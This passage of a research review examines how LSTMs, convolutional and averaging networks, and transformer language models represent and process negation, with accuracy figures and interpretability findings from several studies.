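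LSTMs can therefore learn a good deal about scope, but Fancellu and colleagues found in a 2017 follow-up that they do so partly by relying on punctuation. Across eight English and Chinese collections, the LSTM got 85% of scopes exactly right when punctuation marked both ends and 40% when it did not. On product reviews, a three-line program that extended each scope to the nearest punctuation mark got 77.9% right, compared with 74.9% for the original LSTM and 78.1% for a version that also used the previous word's label. Removing the easy examples from the training data hardly improved results on the difficult ones, probably because too few difficult examples remained.

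These networks were trained with a label for every word and with the negator marked. A sentiment classifier usually gets only one label for a whole sentence or review, so the networks' success does not show that it also learns scope. A direct test would be to train a simple classifier to predict scope from the hidden states of an LSTM trained only on sentiment, as Jumelet and Hupkes did with a language model.

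### What sentiment labels teach on their own

Sentiment labels can teach an LSTM something about negation without explicit help. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on 1.56 million tweets from a public collection, in which each tweet's label depends on whether its emoticon is positive or negative. They then tested it on the 2,000 phrases they had made by negating common sentiment words:

| Classifier | Accuracy on negated phrases |
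|---|---|
| Naive Bayes with words and word pairs | 32.98% |
| Plain recurrent network | 52.00% |
| LSTM | 64.85% |

The test treats every negation as a reversal, so a classifier that labelled every phrase negative would score 50%. The plain network's result is therefore little evidence that it handles negation. The LSTM's result is better evidence, because it got about 1,297 phrases right. Even if it was correct on all 1,000 negated positives, it must have labelled at least about 297 negated negatives positive. Requiring a positive label for negated negatives is strict, given how people rate such phrases. Wang and colleagues don't report separate results for the two kinds of phrase.

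On ordinary tweets, the LSTM was only 0.8 points more accurate than the plain network (87.2% against 86.4%), although it was 12.85 points ahead on the negated phrases.

Training also changed how the network represented negators. Before training on sentiment, their embeddings were similar to those of other adverbs. Wang and colleagues found that "not", "no", "n't", "never" and the capitalised "Not" were among the 20 words whose embeddings changed most, out of the 1,000 most common. Sentiment labels alone were therefore enough to make negators distinctive, but we can't tell from a change in an embedding whether the network treats the word as an operator or as a negative word.

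### More text or more structure?

Later work suggests that training on large amounts of text is more useful than hand-written rules. Krishna and colleagues found that logic rules were ineffective, but that embeddings from ELMo, which is built from LSTMs, gave significantly better results. Their analysis concentrated on sentences of the form "A but B", so it doesn't establish whether the same is true for negation.

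Explicit linguistic training can still help newer networks. In *Polarity Classification with Multitask Learning Syntax Augmentation*, Imran and Gómez-Rodríguez (2026) gave transformers information about grammatical structure during training but not during use. Their better method beat a network without this information on 10 of 11 datasets. A simpler method, training the network to predict grammatical relations as a second task, gave less consistent results. Both methods taught syntax in general, so the gains can't be attributed to teaching negation.

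The scarce-data explanation would be easy to test on Yelp, which has far more examples. Researchers could add Qian and colleagues' negation penalty to an LSTM and train it on increasingly large samples of the reviews. If the network eventually learns the same operation from ordinary training, the penalty's benefit on negated sentences should shrink towards zero.

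## Do networks without recurrence handle negation in a similar way?

In transformers, the networks behind most current language models, "not" can also change the effect of other words, but the network doesn't have to carry it from word to word in a state that fades. Most detailed studies of negation in transformers use factual questions instead of sentiment, so they provide only indirect evidence about LSTM sentiment classifiers. Averaging and convolutional models are simpler networks that also classify sentiment, and they show what happens when a network has little or no access to word order.

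### Averaging and convolutional models

In *Deep Unordered Composition Rivals Syntactic Methods for Text Classification*, Iyyer, Manjunatha and colleagues (2015) trained a network on SST. The network averages the embeddings of the words in a text and passes the average through several nonlinear layers. Even with those layers, it labelled "this movie was not bad" negative. "Not" and "n't" strongly predicted a negative label when given to the network alone, which fits the negative-word account.

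Iyyer and colleagues also collected 92 SST sentences that contain both "but" and either "not" or "n't". The network labelled 53.3% of them correctly, almost five points more than on SST as a whole. But it got only 37.5% of the 48 positive sentences right, which implies about 70% for the 44 negative ones. A recursive network that follows parse trees did little better on the positive sentences, at 41.7%. It also labelled "not bad" negative, though less strongly. So access to sentence structure did not guarantee that a network learned the harder direction, from negative to positive.

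A convolutional network slides small filters along the text, and each filter computes a value from a few neighbouring words at a time. Max-pooling then keeps each filter's highest value. A filter two words wide can respond to "not bad" as a unit, which is close to the stored-pair account.

Koupaee and Wang (2018), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks in NLP*, used filters only one word wide. They plotted the filter values for two SST sentences that differed only in "not", and took reversals in those values as a sign that the network captures negation. But with one-word filters, "not" cannot change how the network processes the next word. The words interact only through max-pooling, where a following "good" or "bad" adds nothing through a filter if "not" already gives that filter its highest value. This can weaken the effect of either word, regardless of word order.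 The network correctly labelled "It isn't great." negative, but it could not recognise "Isn't it great?" as positive.

### How attention lets "not" affect another word

A transformer keeps a separate vector for every word and updates all of them in a series of layers. In each layer, attention copies information between positions. Leaving out some details, one attention head changes the vector h at position i like this:

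```
a_ij = softmax over j of ( q_i · k_j / √d )
h_i  ← h_i + Σ_j a_ij v_j
```

The network computes q_i from the vector at position i, and k_j and v_j from the vector at position j. Both q and k have length d. The weight a_ij sets how much v_j contributes to the new vector at position i. In "not a bad film", an attention head can give "not" a large weight when it updates the vector for "bad", and so add a marker for negation to that vector.

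Negation takes more than adding a marker, because a network that only added vectors would still only count words. After attention, each vector passes through a small nonlinear network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which can transform "bad" differently when the marker is present. Later layers then take the changed vector as input.

These equations don't make the influence of "not" shrink with each word in between, although training can still make a head give more weight to nearby words. Word order is also less of an obstacle. In "Good is not the word I would use", a left-to-right transformer can't revise the vector for "good" using "not", but a later position can attend to both words and combine them.

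### Transformers and sentiment

Accuracy figures for sentiment transformers are encouraging but show little about how the models handle negation. The Learning Interpretability Tool tutorial *Exploring a Sentiment Classifier* tested a BERT-based classifier on the 67 SST development sentences containing "not", and the classifier got 91% right. The classifier also labelled "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." negative and switched to strongly positive when "not" was deleted. The tutorial concludes that the model handles negation correctly, but a classifier that treated "not" as a very negative word could pass both tests. Such a classifier could also reproduce an example in *SentiBERT* (2020), where the prediction switches between "really funny" and "not really funny".

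Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model that was not trained to classify sentiment. From a small set of positive and negative adjectives, they found a direction in the model's vectors that separates the two groups. They then measured where negated words fell along this direction in 27 short examples. Between the first and tenth layers, 96% of the words moved to the other side. Other ways of finding the direction gave figures between 78% and 100%.

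Some of these words were negative. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it.", both "fail" and "doubt" began on the negative side and ended on the positive side. By contrast, the SST-trained LSTM of Arras and colleagues labelled "it never fails to engage us" negative. A stricter test would also track the same words without a negator, since a word's vector changes between layers even without one.

Tigges and colleagues traced part of how a model processes "I would not hesitate". An attention head in an early layer attends from "hesitate" to the previous word if that word is "not", but doesn't if it is "always". A neuron in a later layer responds to "hesitate" only after a negation. Another neuron responds to negative words in general after contractions such as "didn't". The model therefore seems to have both word-specific and more general responses to negation, though these are a few examples and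 the full mechanism is still unknown.

### Construction and suppression

The most detailed account of negation in transformers comes from Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*. Their task is factual completion. They compared prompts such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" with versions that have "not" in place of "indeed", using 648 pairs and six open models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each pair they chose one answer that fits the affirmative prompt, such as "frog", and one that fits the negated prompt, such as "dog". A model was correct if it gave the fitting answer the higher logit. Its sensitivity is the share of pairs in which "not" shifted the balance between the two answers in the right direction:

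| Model | Correct without "not" | Correct with "not" | Sensitivity | Correct with "not", later attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

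"Not" nearly always had an effect, but the effect was often too small to change the answer, so accuracy was near 50%, about what guessing would give. A model that ignored "not" would prefer "frog" with or without it and get only about 5% of the negated prompts right.

Zhou and colleagues considered two ways a model might process "not an amphibian". It could suppress amphibians among the possible answers, or it could construct a representation of the negated concept, which then promotes answers such as "dog". They traced the process in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B:

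- Early attention layers copy "not" to the negated word. By layer 4, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from that word's vector whether the prompt was negated.
- Attention in the middle layers carries the result to the last position, where the model predicts the answer. Blocking attention around layer 14 of Llama sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts.
- MLPs in later layers promote particular answers. For a list of operating systems that are not open source, one component promoted "Windows".

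To examine the middle layers, Zhou and colleagues converted the attention outputs directly into scores for words. When the prompt negated "gas", the outputs promoted "solid", and when it negated "in Asia", they promoted "America". The researchers used another language model to check for such words among the ten most promoted at each of nine layers. They found at least one in more than 80% of the examples, and suppression of the original concept in more than 30%. The criterion for construction is lenient, because one related word at any layer was enough. But the criterion for suppression was similar and was met much less often, which supports the conclusion that construction contributes more.

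The last column of the table concerns the wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues restricted attention from a chosen layer onwards, so that each position could attend only to itself and to the first token, which carries no meaning. Accuracy on negated prompts rose in all six models. They infer that some late attention heads follow a shortcut, in which "amphibian" simply promotes "frog". The gains are somewhat inflated because they come from the best layer for each model. About a third of the answers were still wrong, so the shortcut is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

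### An ambiguous result in GPT-2

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, looked for the attention heads responsible for negation in GPT-2 Small. This task is also next-word completion, with 12,000 sentence pairs built from templates about capitals, abilities, jobs and similar subjects. They measured negation with a score for a target word:

```
score = log P(target | affirmative text) − log P(target | negated text)
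```

They then replaced parts of the model's state on a negated sentence with the corresponding parts from the affirmative one. Replacements in layers 4 to 6 had the largest effects, especially in two attention heads. For sentences about abilities, setting the most influential heads to zero raised the score for all five forms of negation tested, while removing random heads had hardly any effect.

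Al Mofael and colleagues treat a positive score as a failure, so they conclude that removing the heads weakened negation. However, the sign is hard to interpret. If the target after "The capital of France is" is "Paris", adding "not" should make "Paris" less likely, which gives a positive score. By their count, GPT-2 failed on 100% of the sentences about capitals. If the targets were the true answers, the same figure would mean that "not" made the true answer less likely every time.

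They also suggest that the heads may mainly favour affirmative statements, in which case removing them could help the model handle "not". On a separate set of natural sentence pairs, removing the heads changed the score in the opposite direction, though only from 0.762 to 0.755. The experiment therefore shows that a few heads influence how GPT-2 responds to these sentences, but it doesn't show that those heads carry out negation.

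### Repeating the answer that "not" rules out

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested eight models on questions about facts, logical relations and images, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". None of the questions concern sentiment. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version in 37% to 71% of cases. The rates for the commercial models were 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Some of the failures may occur because people rarely ask such questions, so a model may treat the "not" as a mistake.

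Yoon and colleagues examined Gemma 3-12B most closely, using cases in which negation had succeeded. "Not" first affected words such as "the capital of", which determine the kind of answer needed. Its effect passed through those words to the last position in the middle layers. There it changed the model's vector in much the same direction whatever the question, with an average cosine similarity of 0.853 to the mean change (1 would mean identical directions). Subtracting this mean change restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

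After this point, some attention heads attended less to "Spain", which weakened the retrieval of "Madrid". Others attended more to "the capital of", which kept the answer among cities. MLP neurons then promoted an alternative, such as "Paris". They tended to promote the same alternative whatever the original answer was, so the model was especially likely to fail when that alternative was the answer it had to avoid.

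When negation failed, the same changes occurred but were weaker. One head's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when negation succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed. Yoon and colleagues therefore attribute many failures to insufficient suppression. Their intervention only partly supports this. When they removed what the selected heads took from those words, the model still gave the original answer in 94.9% of the failures. Doubling the changes in the MLP neurons reduced this to 58.6%, so promoting an alternative more strongly helped much more than suppressing the original.

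Training Gemma to make larger corrections when it was more confident also helped. After this training on one set of factual questions, it changed its answer in 85.0% of cases on the other five sets, up from 46.9%. Explicit training on negation similarly improved the LSTMs beyond what ordinary training had achieved.

### Which findings depend on recurrence?

In the Yelp GRU, "not" fades over a few words because of how the network stores it. A transformer need not lose the information that quickly, but it may still misidentify the scope of negation. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) gave two language models ten examples of how to mark scope in sentences from reviews, then tested them on new sentences. They did not test sentiment in this task. Qwen3-4B got 76.0% right when it had to copy out the words in the scope but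 only 32.6% when it had to give the last word, so the results depend heavily on the form of the answer.

Newer recurrent models such as xLSTM, RWKV and Mamba also carry a state from word to word. A search found no interpretability work on negation in these models.

It is unclear whether transformers represent negation separately from other kinds of modification. In the GRU, negators and intensifiers use the same two directions. The transformer studies mostly compare negated sentences with affirmative ones, which cannot show whether negators and intensifiers share directions in transformers. Zhou and colleagues did find a direction that separates "not" from the emphatic word "indeed", but the GRU's modifier subspace would also separate them, because negators and intensifiers lie on opposite sides of it. Comparing "not bad", "very bad" and "bad" inside a sentiment transformer would be more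 informative.

Removing the relevant component damages negation in networks with and without recurrence. In the GRU, the removal also disabled intensification. Yoon and colleagues isolated negation better because they derived their direction from pairs that differ only in the negator, but subtracting that direction failed to restore the original answer in at least half of the cases. They changed only the last position, so later layers could still pick up traces of "not" from other words. A recurrent network has fewer places to keep such traces, so complete removal is easier to attempt.

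The factual studies leave little doubt that a transformer can have a working response to negation and still answer wrongly. An LSTM has no direct counterpart to the late attention heads that Zhou and colleagues hold responsible, but its correction for negation could also be too weak to change the answer. This could explain some of the LSTM errors on phrases like "not bad". A simple way to measure sensitivity in a sentiment LSTM would be to compare the logits for "bad" and "not bad" and count how often "not" moves them in the right direction even when the label stays negative.
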